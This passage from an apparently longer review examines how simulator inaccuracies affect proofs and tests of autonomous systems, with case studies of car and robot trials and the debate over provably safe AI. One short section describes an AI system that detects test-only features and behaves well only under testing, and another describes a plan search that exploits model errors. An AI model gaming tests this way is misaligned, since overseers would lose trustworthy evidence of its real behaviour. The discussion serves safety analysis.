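The test case was a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles an hour as a pedestrian steps out. When the fast simulator differed only in using time steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1, the method needed 15,230 steps in the accurate simulator to find a collision, compared with 44,800 for a direct search. When the accurate simulator had a much more elaborate perception system, the method needed 6,330 steps there, compared with 135,000. The searches in the fast simulator took another 25,600 and 100,000 steps respectively, so the method saves a lot of computing time only if those steps run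 much faster.

Koren and colleagues acknowledge that some failures in the accurate simulator may have no counterpart in the less accurate one, and that starting the search from the less accurate simulator's failures can make these harder to find. They say this bias matters little if the aim is to find one instructive failure, but that it could lead to a serious underestimate of the total probability of failure.

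In *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024) let the search program switch between simulators. Their method, Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to the margins seen so far and uses it to predict the margin for every scenario, with a measure of uncertainty for each prediction. The model treats the margin in the accurate simulator as a constant times the margin in the faster one, plus a gap that varies by scenario and is estimated as results come in. The program then picks the scenario and simulator with the most expected information about the worst case per unit of computing time.

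A counterexample counts as real if the AI also fails on it in the most accurate simulator. Searching across simulators of differing accuracy raised the share of real counterexamples by about 26 percent for a pole-balancing task, 30 percent for a lunar lander and 12 percent for highway driving, compared with searching only the less accurate ones. Compared with searching only the most accurate simulator, it reduced the simulation effort per real counterexample by between about 3 and 70 percent, depending on the task and the number of simulators. But in four of the five tasks, searching only the most accurate simulator found more counterexamples in the same number of runs.

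These "real" failures all happened in simulators, not on physical machines. In the pole-balancing task, the "less accurate" simulator was the standard version of a well-known test problem, and the researchers made the "more accurate" one mainly by doubling the force on the cart and calculating the motion more carefully. The results show that the method can correct a less accurate simulator towards a better one. It can't correct errors that both simulators share, and for the same reason, a failure can be false even when two simulators agree on it.

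### What it means when nothing fails

If a random campaign of n runs finds no failures, the calculation behind the 275 million miles of road testing also gives an upper limit on p, the failure rate in the model. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So 10,000 clean runs show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate in the model is below 3 in 10,000.

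That may be less reassuring than it sounds, because a prototype with the ACAS X rate of 1.7 near collisions per 10,000 encounters would have about a 17 percent chance of getting through 10,000 random encounters without one.

To put an upper limit on the real failure rate, the tester has to add the rate of missed failures to the simulated failure rate, and only paired trials can measure missed failures. By the same 3/n rule, if 300 random pairs contain no missed failure, the rate of missed failures is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. With a million simulations without a failure as well, the real failure rate is below 1.0003 percent with at least 90 percent confidence, because the two 5 percent risks add up. In the example at the start of this section, the simulator misses 2 failures in 10,000 scenarios. To show that the rate is no higher than that, the tester would need about 15,000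 paired trials without a missed failure.

The rule also requires fresh random scenarios, drawn in the proportions the car will meet in use. If the engineers keep repairing the car until it passes the same 10,000 scenarios, that result does not support the bound, and they need a new set.

A search that finds no failures gives no such bound. Lee and colleagues found no near collision in the other 82 situations, but they couldn't tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. The search may well have examined dangerous cases that random runs would almost never reach, but nobody knows what fraction of the failures it would have found.

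### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

Paired trials can correct the model's average score as well as put a limit on its error. Suppose a robot averages 0.80 over 2,000 simulated attempts. In 60 paired trials, it averages 0.78 in simulation and 0.70 in reality. The simulator overestimates the score by 0.08, and subtracting this from 0.80 gives a corrected estimate of 0.72. This method is called prediction-powered inference.

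This method beats using the 60 real trials alone only if the simulator predicts individual results well enough. If real and simulated scores are equally spread out and have correlation r, the variance of the difference between them is 2(1 − r) times the variance of the real scores. With plenty of simulations, the method therefore helps only when r is above one half. At r = 0.72, the variance of the estimate is 56 percent of what the real trials alone would give.

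Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried this with a robot arm picking up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They copied each object into a simulator and gave partial scores for results such as a grasp without a proper release. For a policy with a correlation of 0.72, the 90 percent confidence interval was 0.16 wide with 60 paired trials and up to 700 extra simulations, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. They estimated that using simulation reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by over 25 percent. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, they estimated a reduction of over 20 percent.

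They then dropped the hardest starting position for the second policy. The remaining real results varied less, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and the simulations saved nothing, although the same policy and simulator had given useful results with that position included. When the researchers resampled their simulated results up to 50,000 times, the benefit levelled off within 5,000 because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 real trials.

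The researchers adjusted the simulated lighting until the robot performed as well as possible, which tends to make the simulated results too optimistic. This would be alarming in a purely simulated test, but the paired trials correct the average for it. The guarantee also assumes that the extra simulated objects resemble the real ones. No large library of matched real and simulated objects exists, so the researchers took the extra objects from a separate collection and filtered out the unsuitable ones.

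Control variates are a closely related method in which the tester also estimates how much weight to give the simulator. With the ideal weight and unlimited simulation, the remaining variance is 1 − r² times the original, so even a poor simulator does not increase it. With few real trials, however, the tester can underestimate the remaining variance and report an interval that is too narrow. In tests between two simulators, Badithela and colleagues found that such intervals could contain the true value less often as they added simulations. Their method avoids this with intervals that are valid for any number of trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) similarly uses prediction-powered inference in a benchmark for robot manipulation.

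All of these methods estimate an average, which is a poor guide to rare failures. In the example with 10,000 scenarios, 60 random paired trials have only about a 1 percent chance of including either of the 2 missed failures, so the correction would almost certainly not account for them. The confidence interval would still be valid, but an interval 0.16 wide can't distinguish a robot that fails once in a hundred attempts from one that fails once in ten thousand.

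Choosing the real trials deliberately can help. In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) first run many simulations to map where the model predicts failure. They then run real trials in the regions it predicts are safe, since that is where missed failures would be. After the first batch, they fit a statistical model that predicts the risk of each scenario. For each further trial, they choose a scenario that the statistical model currently predicts is safe and that is far from earlier trials, then update the predictions.

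They tested the method on a robot arm pushing a T-shaped block, with 20 real trials, and on a small racing car, with 30. They then checked the predictions against 20 new hardware runs for each. For the arm, simulation alone predicted 1 of the 9 real failures (11 percent), while the combined method predicted 8 (89 percent). For the car, the share of real failures predicted rose from 36 to 100 percent. The combined method also raised slightly more false alarms for the arm, correctly clearing 9 of the 11 safe runs instead of 10.

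The simulators had missed these failures for simple reasons. One ignored the limits of the arm's reach, and the other ignored how the car's tyres slip at high speed. Failures were also common, and each depended on only two numbers. For the arm, these were the block's starting coordinates, and for the car, they were its speed and the width of its curving path. Twenty or thirty trials can cover a two-dimensional map reasonably well. If the car also failed when its battery was low, the map would not include battery charge, and the engineers would find out only if the battery happened to run down during a trial.

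## The arguments over whether proofs or tests lose more

A wrong world model can spoil both proofs and tests, and researchers disagree about which it spoils more. Most of the public argument is about proofs, because some of their advocates have promised a great deal. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that building AI to provably meet human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says he wants harm to be impossible "according to the laws of physics". In a paper with Dalrymple and colleagues, both men would accept a weaker guarantee, an upper limit on the probability of harm that holds only relative to a world model.

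Two critics, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, have set out their objections at length. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library that about a million developers use. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Dalrymple proposal, has answered both. She now directs *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research.

### When engineers can replay a failure

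Dickson mainly objects that a mathematical proof is about symbols and rules, and nobody has a complete set of rules for a street or a human body. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to check every state the lander's onboard computing could reach for design errors. That ruled out a class of bugs, but it proved nothing about the descent itself, and the computer could still have failed because of a short circuit.

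According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20 percent of the risk. If so, removing every software fault would cut the failure rate from 50 percent to about 40. Similarly, he says companies formally verify parts of the software in self-driving cars, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that adding a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers asked directly what could go wrong and why. He wants formal verification to be one method among several. But in a later exchange with Ammann's supporters and critics, he called it "risible" to claim that anyone can build over-approximations of the relevant systems that are both sound and non-vacuous.

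"Non-vacuous" means tight enough to prove something useful. In the braking example, an engineer worried about ice could have the model allow every deceleration from 0.5 m/s² upwards. The model would then cover nearly any road, but the car could need 225 metres to stop from 15 m/s. A proof that it never hits anything would require that much clear road ahead, which city streets rarely have.

Neither critic compares proofs with counterexamples, but their objections suggest an argument that tests lose less. A proof is a claim about every behaviour, so one omitted behaviour can defeat it. Suppose engineers prove that the car will stop within 28.1 metres, using a model that allows decelerations from 4 to 9 m/s². On black ice, where the car can decelerate at only 1 m/s², it needs 112.5 metres. A collision that engineers found in the same model at 6 m/s² is still real, because the car does sometimes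 brake at that rate, whether or not the model includes ice.

The opposite error, in which the model includes a behaviour that does not occur in reality, wastes only a tester's time. In the earlier campaign, 50 of the 58 reported failures were false. Replaying all 58 would mean 50 wasted trips to the test track, but the tester would still have the 8 real failures.

Replay also avoids a problem Dickson raises about machines that come with proofs. Even if the proof is correct, the buyer has to know that the physical machine is the one the proof describes, with no manufacturing defects or hidden backdoors. Replaying a failure on the physical machine shows that this machine fails, whether or not it matches its documentation.

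All of this assumes that someone can replay the counterexample. Tegmark's examples of harm include a designer pandemic and an AI that hacks the nuclear codes and starts a war, and nobody can replay those. The world model is then the only evidence that the failure could happen, so the developers must either give up a useful system because of a failure that may be impossible or dismiss a failure that may be real.

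Sorting out false alarms can also lead engineers to discard real failures that are rare. Suppose a simulated crash is real but depends on such fine timing that the physical car reproduces it in 2 percent of attempts. There is a 36 percent chance that fifty replays will all miss it, and it takes 149 to bring that chance below 5 percent. Engineers who stop after fifty may well label the failure as spurious.

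### When nothing fails

The argument from replay is about failures that a test finds. Developers also use tests to justify releasing a system, and concluding that a system is safe to deploy because tests found no failures is, like a proof, a claim about all its behaviours. A model that omits black ice undermines this claim just as it undermines a proof, and there is no failure to replay in either case.

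| Result in the model | If the model contains something unreal | If the model omits something real |
|---|---|---|
| A failure | May be spurious | Still stands |
| No failure in a test campaign | Still stands, though some runs were wasted | May hide a real failure |
| A proof of safety | Still stands, though it was harder to get | May hide a real failure |

The last two rows are nearly the same, which is the strongest reason to think that proofs and tests lose equally.

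Dalrymple and colleagues press this point against people who would rely on testing alone. They write that any empirical evaluation ultimately rests on "relatively strong assumptions", such as that the test inputs resemble those the system will meet in use. In their simplest example, a car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and they infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles. (That is a little generous, since a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without a failure.) The inference no longer holds if other drivers change their behaviour.

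They also describe a more worrying case, in which an AI system detects features unique to the test environment and behaves well only there. Any visible flaw in a simulator could serve as such a feature. Better sampling inside the simulator wouldn't help, because every run contains the flaw. A proof would have the same weakness if its world model allowed only camera images that look simulated. If the world model allowed every image a camera could produce, the system would have no test-only feature to detect.

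Ammann gives a more general defence of proofs. She argues that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the real world, and that it isn't clear proofs need more of them, or more doubtful ones, than other methods do. Dalrymple and colleagues go further. They write that if nobody can build a world model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then it is presumably impossible to ensure this at all.

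The claim that proofs and tests lose equally seems too strong for tests on real roads. A fleet that drives through a northern winter will meet black ice even if none of its engineers ever thought of it. The engineers do have to assume that next year's roads will resemble this year's, but they don't have to list everything on them, as someone building a simulator by hand does. So the claim works best when the proof and the test use the same model.

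It also applies only to tests that people use as assurance. A tester who is looking for faults doesn't need a complete search. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave, turns up concrete failures that developers can fix. The failures that a red team confirms are just as useful if it misses others.

Hatfield-Dodds's library, Hypothesis, is a tool of this kind. A programmer states a property that should always hold, and Hypothesis tries randomised inputs, looking for one that breaks it. Spurious failures are much less likely because it runs the program itself instead of a description of it.

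The same campaign can serve both purposes, and people may not notice when the purpose changes. In the earlier campaign, the 2 failures the simulator missed did no damage while the engineers were repairing the 8 it showed, but they matter a great deal once somebody offers the clean rerun as a reason to release the car.

Proof tools have both uses too. PropCheck can report a design error that no simulation triggered, and a failed proof often comes with a counterexample. A behaviour missing from the world model undermines the claim that no faults remain, whether that claim rests on a theorem or a million simulated miles.

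### Models that err on the safe side

A proof could still lose less than a test if engineers can control which way the model is wrong. Ammann argues this by distinguishing accuracy from exactness. A model that predicts a temperature of 43.2 will nearly always be wrong, but one that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 can be right every time, and that may be all the specification requires. The model uses probabilities where engineers know them. Where they don't, it allows a range of values, and the proof has to work for every value in the range.

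Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours, with no claim about which is likely, and having the verifier check them all. They also point out that a regulator can challenge a written assumption, such as "deceleration is never below 4 m/s²".

It is hard to make the model both wide enough to be safe and narrow enough to be useful. An online comment on Dalrymple and colleagues' paper gives the example of checking computer code. Even a conservative model has to distinguish safe code from code with an undiscovered security hole, or it would block all code. To do that, the model has to be good at predicting, and making it conservative doesn't make it better at that.

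Tegmark and Omohundro, for example, want machines that synthesise DNA to operate only with a proof of safety, but Hatfield-Dodds thinks proving the DNA safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argues that precisely predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. He notes that in 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

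Ammann replies that nobody needs that much detail. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to show that no pairing of one of its proteins with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. This check would also reject some helpful gene therapies because it is an over-approximation. She concedes that even this is too hard at present.

It is a good answer to Dickson's point about simulating bodies, but it also shows how a world model can omit some kinds of harm. Her check is for viral infection. Dickson mentions that someone might also do harm by inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA with a gene-editing tool, and Dalrymple and colleagues' own specification includes toxic substances. A model that soundly over-approximates viral entry could still omit both.

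Omohundro's version is narrower. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. This is much more plausible, because the biology goes into the list and the proof doesn't need any. But if the board approves a harmful sequence by mistake, the machine will make it and the proof will still be correct.

Ammann's other example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned to play in a simulation. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball, which the developers approximated with three extra springs. Ammann reports that this was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But she acknowledges that the approximation had no certified error bound, so a proof in that simulation would not have held for the real robot. The robot is evidence that a rough model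 can be good enough for training, but that evidence came from matches against real opponents, where misjudging a ball loses only a point.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more abstract reason for optimism. They argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow. A burglar needs only one route into a building that works, while a guard needs to know every route. Similarly, an AI could predict the world well enough to succeed at one plan without anyone having a model that covers every harmful plan.

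This exchange leaves out a further problem. If a powerful AI searches for the best plan that comes with a proof of safety, the search will favour plans that benefit from the model's mistakes, as training in a simulator does. For example, if the model assumes that a car can always brake at 5 m/s² or more, and the AI is minimising travel time, a car moving at 15 m/s will start braking exactly 22.5 metres before the stop line. This plan is provably safe in the model, but the real car will cross the line if its brakes are any weaker than assumed. Requiring a safety margin would help if somebody knows how large the model's error is.

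Ammann thinks the approach suits domains with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't recommend it for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular people do. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates consider only well-understood, closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but argue that the approach is important because current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. Ammann herself argues that it is important because many narrow applications, especially in critical infrastructure, could together greatly reduce risk. The two come closest to agreeing about software. Ammann thinks verified code could greatly improve cybersecurity, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to develop it, though he doesn't accept this as a substitute for work on AI safety.

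### Monitoring the model in operation

Ammann wants a run-time monitor as a further defence, as does Dalrymple's group. If the model predicts a deceleration between 4 and 9 and the sensors report a value outside that range, the monitor hands control to a simpler backup. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's 2026 thesis, describes systems in which a certificate covers the combined behaviour of the main controller, the monitor and the backup.

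One such design requires little proof about the main controller. The proof covers the backup and shows the situations from which it can still bring the system to safety. At each step, the monitor checks whether the main controller would take the system out of this recoverable region within two steps. If so, the backup takes over at the next step.

For the car at 15 m/s, with a worst-case deceleration of 5 m/s², the recoverable region ends 22.5 metres from the obstacle. At ten steps a second, the car covers 1.5 metres per step. When it is 24 metres away, two more steps would take it to 21 metres, which is too close to stop, so the backup brakes after one step, at 22.5 metres. The car then stops just in time even in the worst case the model allows, and this holds even if the main controller is a large neural network that nobody understands.

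Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea, but adds that it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". He is right about a guarantee that covers the world. The proposal guarantees only that the system is safe if the model holds, and a monitor checks whether it does, so it is consistent to want both. His remark does count against the word "guaranteed". A system that needs a monitor is safe unless the model fails in a way that the monitor misses or detects too late, and a proof inside the model does not estimate how often that happens.

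On black ice, a monitor can detect a model error too late to prevent a crash. The backup starts braking 22.5 metres from the obstacle, and the car slows at 1 m/s² instead of the minimum of 5 m/s² assumed in the model. A tenth of a second later, the monitor has detected that the model is wrong, but the car is now 21 metres from the obstacle and needs 111 metres to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 48 km/h. A road-temperature sensor could have given an earlier warning, but only if an engineer had thought of ice, and the engineer could then have included ice in the model.

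Monitors also raise false alarms, and one that checks ten times a second and is falsely triggered once in 100,000 checks will interrupt a drive about every 2.8 hours. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving isn't safe, so the backup has to handle the surrounding traffic after every alarm. Widening the monitor's limits reduces alarms but makes it miss more real departures.

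The same authors suggest giving a system permission to act for only a short time, then checking it again before it continues. This helps with errors that build up, such as a drifting estimate of the car's position, because each check can start from a fresh measurement. It helps less with sudden errors. If the model has the same small chance of being wrong at every step, dividing a ten-minute drive into 600 one-second guarantees doesn't change the chance of an error somewhere in the drive.

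Monitoring can be used with tests as well as proofs. A car that passed its tests in a simulator can carry a monitor that compares its sensor readings with the simulator's predictions. A proof has one practical advantage, which is that engineers can read what to measure, and the limits, from its assumptions. After simulation tests, they have to work out which features of the simulator the passing result depended on.

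### The programme's move towards software

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice has changed direction since the exchange. ARIA's call for proposals (2025) described a programme that would combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that identifies and limits the risks from other AI systems. That November, Dalrymple said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme's toolkit would no longer focus narrowly on controlling physical systems. His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

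In 2026 ARIA dropped a planned second phase of projects on physical systems, though the existing ones continue. It now lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million between them. The official reasons are that AI has advanced faster than expected and that the agency no longer assumes developers will keep high-risk models from being openly available. Dalrymple also said that feedback comes much faster in information technology. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

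The thesis still names energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, and it doesn't concede that physical world models are too hard. But it does move the work to software, where Dickson expects proofs to do the most good. A program's text exactly describes at least part of the system, and no one has such a description of a street. The proof still depends on assumptions about the hardware and the attacker, and verified software has had bugs. Hatfield-Dodds was worried about the specifications and the assumptions around them. Ammann writes that trust concentrates in both as AI takes over more of the proving, and that people will have to audit them carefully.

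### What the answer depends on

Much of this disagreement is about facts that the participants haven't measured. One is how often a simulated failure happens again in reality. If 14 percent of reported failures are real, a team needs about 7 replays to confirm each real one, and if 2 percent are real, it needs about 50. Both numbers double if a real failure shows up in only half of its replays. At some point there are so many false alarms that the team stops checking the reports.

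Another question is whether models usually make a system look better or worse than it is. The answer matters more for proofs and clean test results. If a simulator tends to make the system look better, a pass is weak evidence, with or without a proof. An over-approximation is meant to ensure that the model errs only toward false failures, but it does so only if its assumed limits are correct.

How easily a failure can be replayed varies most of all. A programmer can rerun a failing input thousands of times for almost nothing. A team with a test track can repeat a near-collision perhaps a few dozen times, with no people in the road. No replay is acceptable for an engineered virus, so a predicted outbreak and a proof that no outbreak can happen both depend on the same untested assumptions about biology.

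## Trials that repeat simulated tests on physical vehicles and in other simulators

Repeating simulated tests on a physical vehicle is the most direct way to measure how often simulated failures recur in reality. Few teams have done this, because a day on a test track yields only a couple of dozen runs. The existing trials are small, but they have found both false failures and real failures that the simulator missed. They also suggest that false failures are hard to distinguish from real ones that happen only some of the time.

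### A car and a hesitating pedestrian

Fremont and colleagues ran one of these trials in 2020 with a full-size car. They scanned the streets of a test site in Concord, California, and built a virtual copy in the LGSVL driving simulator. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving program, drove both the simulated car and the real one, a Lincoln MKZ. In every test, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then walks on. Three numbers define each test: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off, how far they walk before stopping, and how long they stop.

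The specification required a distance of 2.5 metres between the car and the pedestrian, which the researchers measured from centre to centre. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so a run could pass with the pedestrian's centre 40 centimetres from the bumper.

They drew 1,294 tests at random, and 2 percent (about 26) broke the rule in the simulator. From plots of the results, they picked seven to repeat on the track: two that had failed (F1 and F2), three that had passed but lay close to failures (M1 to M3), and two that had passed with only passes around them (S1 and S2). A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Eight people took half a day to set up and another half-day to make about 25 runs, 23 of which appear in the results. Each margin below is the smallest distance in that run minus 2.5 metres.

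| Case | Margin in the simulator (m) | Margins on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | −0.27 | −0.44, −0.26, 1.52, 3.69 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | −0.59 | −0.06, 0.74, −0.92, −0.26 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 1.55 | 4.70, 5.39 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 2.28 | 0.90, 5.51, 11.88, 5.55, 5.98 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 3.35 | −0.56, 3.86, 3.23 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 2.95 | 0.29, 6.00, 5.35 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 3.45 | 3.86, 6.50 | 0 of 2 |

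Five of the eight runs of the failing cases were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of the passing cases, 14 were safe.

### How many replays it takes

Both failures were real, but neither case failed every time. A team that replayed F1 once would have had about an even chance of seeing a pass, and might well have dismissed the failure as a simulator error. If F1 fails half the time, a team needs five replays to bring the chance of seeing only passes below 5 percent, which takes about an hour of track time at 10 to 15 minutes a run. Replaying each of the roughly 26 simulated failures five times would take the crew more than five days.

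The replays also did not exactly match the simulated tests. The platform could not trigger itself, so someone started a countdown when the car moved off and then started the dummy by hand. This probably explains some of the spread in the table, such as the range from 0.9 to 11.9 metres for M2. A pass on the track could therefore mean that the simulated failure was false, that the track test was slightly different, or that the car passed by chance.

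A matching verdict is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same verdict can have different causes. Fremont and colleagues replayed the track recordings to find out what went wrong in Apollo. In the F1 run where the car hit the dummy, Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In the other unsafe run of F1, Apollo seems to have detected the dummy but kept switching between giving way and overtaking. In one run of F2, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The two unsafe runs of F1 therefore probably had different causes, and an engineer who repaired only the planning software would leave the detection fault that caused the collision.

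### The failure the simulator missed

The missed failure came from M3. The closest approach was 5.85 metres in the simulator but 1.94 metres in one of the three track runs, which the researchers describe as a very near miss. M3 had the second-largest simulated margin of the seven cases, larger than that of S1, which they had picked as robustly safe. They had still labelled M3 marginal because similar tests had failed.

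The real margin was larger than the simulated one in 17 of the 23 runs, so this simulator usually made the car look worse than it was, but it also missed a failure.

The rate of one missed failure in 15 runs can't be applied to the whole campaign. It would imply that about 85 of the roughly 1,268 simulated passes hid a failure, more than three times the number of failures the simulator reported. But ten of the 15 runs came from cases that the researchers had deliberately chosen close to failures, and most of the 1,268 are probably not like that. Even if the 15 runs had been a random sample, one missed failure would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 32 percent. The figure of five in eight can't be generalized either, because the researchers took both failing cases from the largest cluster of failures. They left out another group, with long starting delays, because it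 was harder to reproduce with the track equipment.

The margin rule settles a case only when the simulated margin is larger than the possible error, so Fremont and colleagues measured how far the real and simulated cars' paths differed. They simulated four of the track runs five more times each, using the settings actually achieved on the track. Their measure, the Skorokhod distance, is the worst mismatch in either position or timing. Two paths are 1 apart if they differ by a metre at one point, or if they are identical but one runs a second late. The average distances between the real and simulated paths ranged from 5.05 to 10.88. No simulated margin was larger than 3.45 metres, so the rule settles none of the seven cases.

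These distances mix metres and seconds, so we can only roughly compare them with a margin in metres. The table of margins allows a cleaner check. Between the simulator and the worst track run, M3 lost 3.91 metres of margin, which is more than the whole margin in any of the seven cases.

The average mismatch along the whole path was much smaller, between 0.90 and 1.39, and the real and simulated paths look alike on a map. But a low average offers little assurance when a single moment of large mismatch is enough to break the rule. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator modeled a slight uphill slope imprecisely. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was good enough to find useful tests but not to derive guarantees about the real car.

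### A model car and its virtual copy

Small cars make hundreds of paired tests affordable. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used the Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale electric car, on an 11-metre indoor track with no traffic. They matched the simulated camera to the real one and built the virtual track from a photograph of the physical track. They tested three neural network designs, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, whose only task was to keep the car in its lane.

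All the networks could drive 50 laps without leaving the road. To make them fail, the researchers distorted the camera images in real time with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. They ran one lap in the simulator and one on the physical track for each of the 285 combinations of network, effect and strength. A lap counted as a failure if the car left the road, and as a severe failure if it didn't get back.

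| | Failed physically | Passed physically |
|---|---|---|
| **Failed in the simulator** | about 181 | about 18 |
| **Passed in the simulator** | 25 | 61 |

The bottom row comes directly from the published results. The top row is calculated by subtraction and is approximate, because the counts of simulated passes in two published tables differ by two.

Twenty-five of the 86 simulated passes (29 percent) were missed failures, and 21 of those were severe. Only about 9 percent of the roughly 199 simulated failures were false alarms. The first share was higher only because the distortions were so harsh that 72 percent of the physical laps failed. The simulator missed 12 percent of the real failures but raised a false alarm for 23 percent of the settings that were really harmless. If those two rates held in a campaign where only one test in 1,000 really fails, the simulator would report about 260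 false alarms for every real failure it found.

The overall failure rates were almost the same, about 70 percent in the simulator and 72 percent on the track, but about 43 of the 285 verdicts differed between the two. A team that compared only the overall rates would have seen hardly any reality gap.

Stocco and colleagues also tried adversarial attacks, which add a pattern to every image, calculated to push the steering one way. This time the simulator erred toward false alarms. Of 36 attacks, 32 caused a failure in the simulator and 22 did on the physical track, which made 10 false alarms and no missed failures. The researchers think that noise and variation in real images make the pattern less effective. They conclude that developers can reliably test this kind of attack in simulation alone. That seems too strong, because a failure can be missed only when the simulated car passes, and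 it passed only four times.

The same simulator overestimated the car's performance under severe blur and underestimated it under attack. Developers therefore have to check whether a simulator is too optimistic separately for each kind of disturbance.

Comparing only steering angles could have missed the problem in this trial. In normal driving, the angles in the simulator and on the track were statistically indistinguishable for all three designs, but the cars' positions in the lane differed significantly, and the physical car followed a jerkier path. Each steering command changes the next camera image, so the mechanical delays of a real car can alter its route even if the network produces much the same mix of commands.

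An important weakness of the design is that the researchers trained each network twice, once on simulator laps and once on physical laps, so the networks in each pair differ as well as the worlds they were tested in. Some of the 25 missed failures may come from the training rather than the simulator. A developer would normally want to know how the same network behaves in both places.

### Choosing which passes to replay

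Replaying all 86 simulated passes is practical with a toy car but not with a real one. Stocco and colleagues therefore looked for a sign in the simulator that could have revealed the 25 missed failures. They fed each simulated image through the network 64 times, switching off a different random part of it each time, and measured how much the steering angle varied. A large variation suggests that the network's prediction is uncertain.

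For each design, they then considered replaying only the passes with above-median uncertainty. This would have meant 42 replays, 21 of which would have failed, compared with about 12 in a random choice of 42. The 44 passes they would have skipped included four missed failures, all severe.

Stocco and colleagues describe this as missing 5 percent, or four of all 86 passes. But a safety engineer would probably care more that those four are 19 percent of the 21 severe failures hidden among the passes.

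The researchers knew about these four only because they had physical results for every setting. A team that skipped half of its replays wouldn't learn what it had missed unless it also replayed a random sample of the skipped tests. A more fundamental limit is that the uncertainty comes from simulated images, so it can help identify a lap that the network barely completed, but not a hazard that the simulator leaves out.

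### When the same simulation gives different results

Stocco and colleagues drove each setting once in each world, so it is unclear how many of the differing verdicts would also have changed on a second lap in the same world. Repeated runs can differ even in a simulator. When Fremont and colleagues ran the same simulation five times, the paths differed by 1.11 to 3.67 on average, on the same scale of metres or seconds as before. LGSVL is deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or from the timing of the connection between the two programs.

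Testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with nothing changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati studied such tests in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024). According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025), Amini and colleagues found that flaky tests are common across several simulators and can significantly affect the results, and they trained classifiers to recognise such tests from a few runs.

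Flaky tests can make a simulator look less accurate than it is. If a test fails 30 percent of the time both in a perfect simulator and on the road, a team that runs it once in each will get different verdicts 42 percent of the time. Half of those differences will look like false alarms and half like missed failures, even though the simulator has the failure rate right. A team can avoid this problem by repeating the test in both settings and comparing the failure rates. Repeating it in the simulator is easy, but each extra run on Fremont's track took a crew 10 to 15 minutes.

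Variation between repeated runs matters more when the car drives close to the limit for failure. Before their main experiment, Sorokin and colleagues ran each of their driving systems ten times on each of 16 simulated roads. The car's largest distance from the centre of the lane varied by less than 0.7 metres between runs and never reached the failure threshold of 2.2 metres. Variation of that size could easily change the verdict for a car that normally strays two metres from the centre, but not for one that normally stays within a metre.

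### Replaying failures in other simulators

A second simulator is much cheaper than a test track, so many teams might prefer to replay failures there. Sorokin and colleagues tested how well failures carry over between three simulators common in research. BeamNG models how a vehicle's body deforms, while Udacity and Donkey treat it as rigid. They tested three lane-keeping networks: DAVE-2 again, a transformer called ViT, and TCP, which also takes a planned route as input. Each test was a road, and a search program bent and stretched the roads to find ones where the car left its lane.

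The researchers call a failure valid if it occurs in all three simulators. To check this, they sampled failures from each search and ran each one five times in every simulator the search had not used. A failure counted as valid only if the car left its lane in every run.

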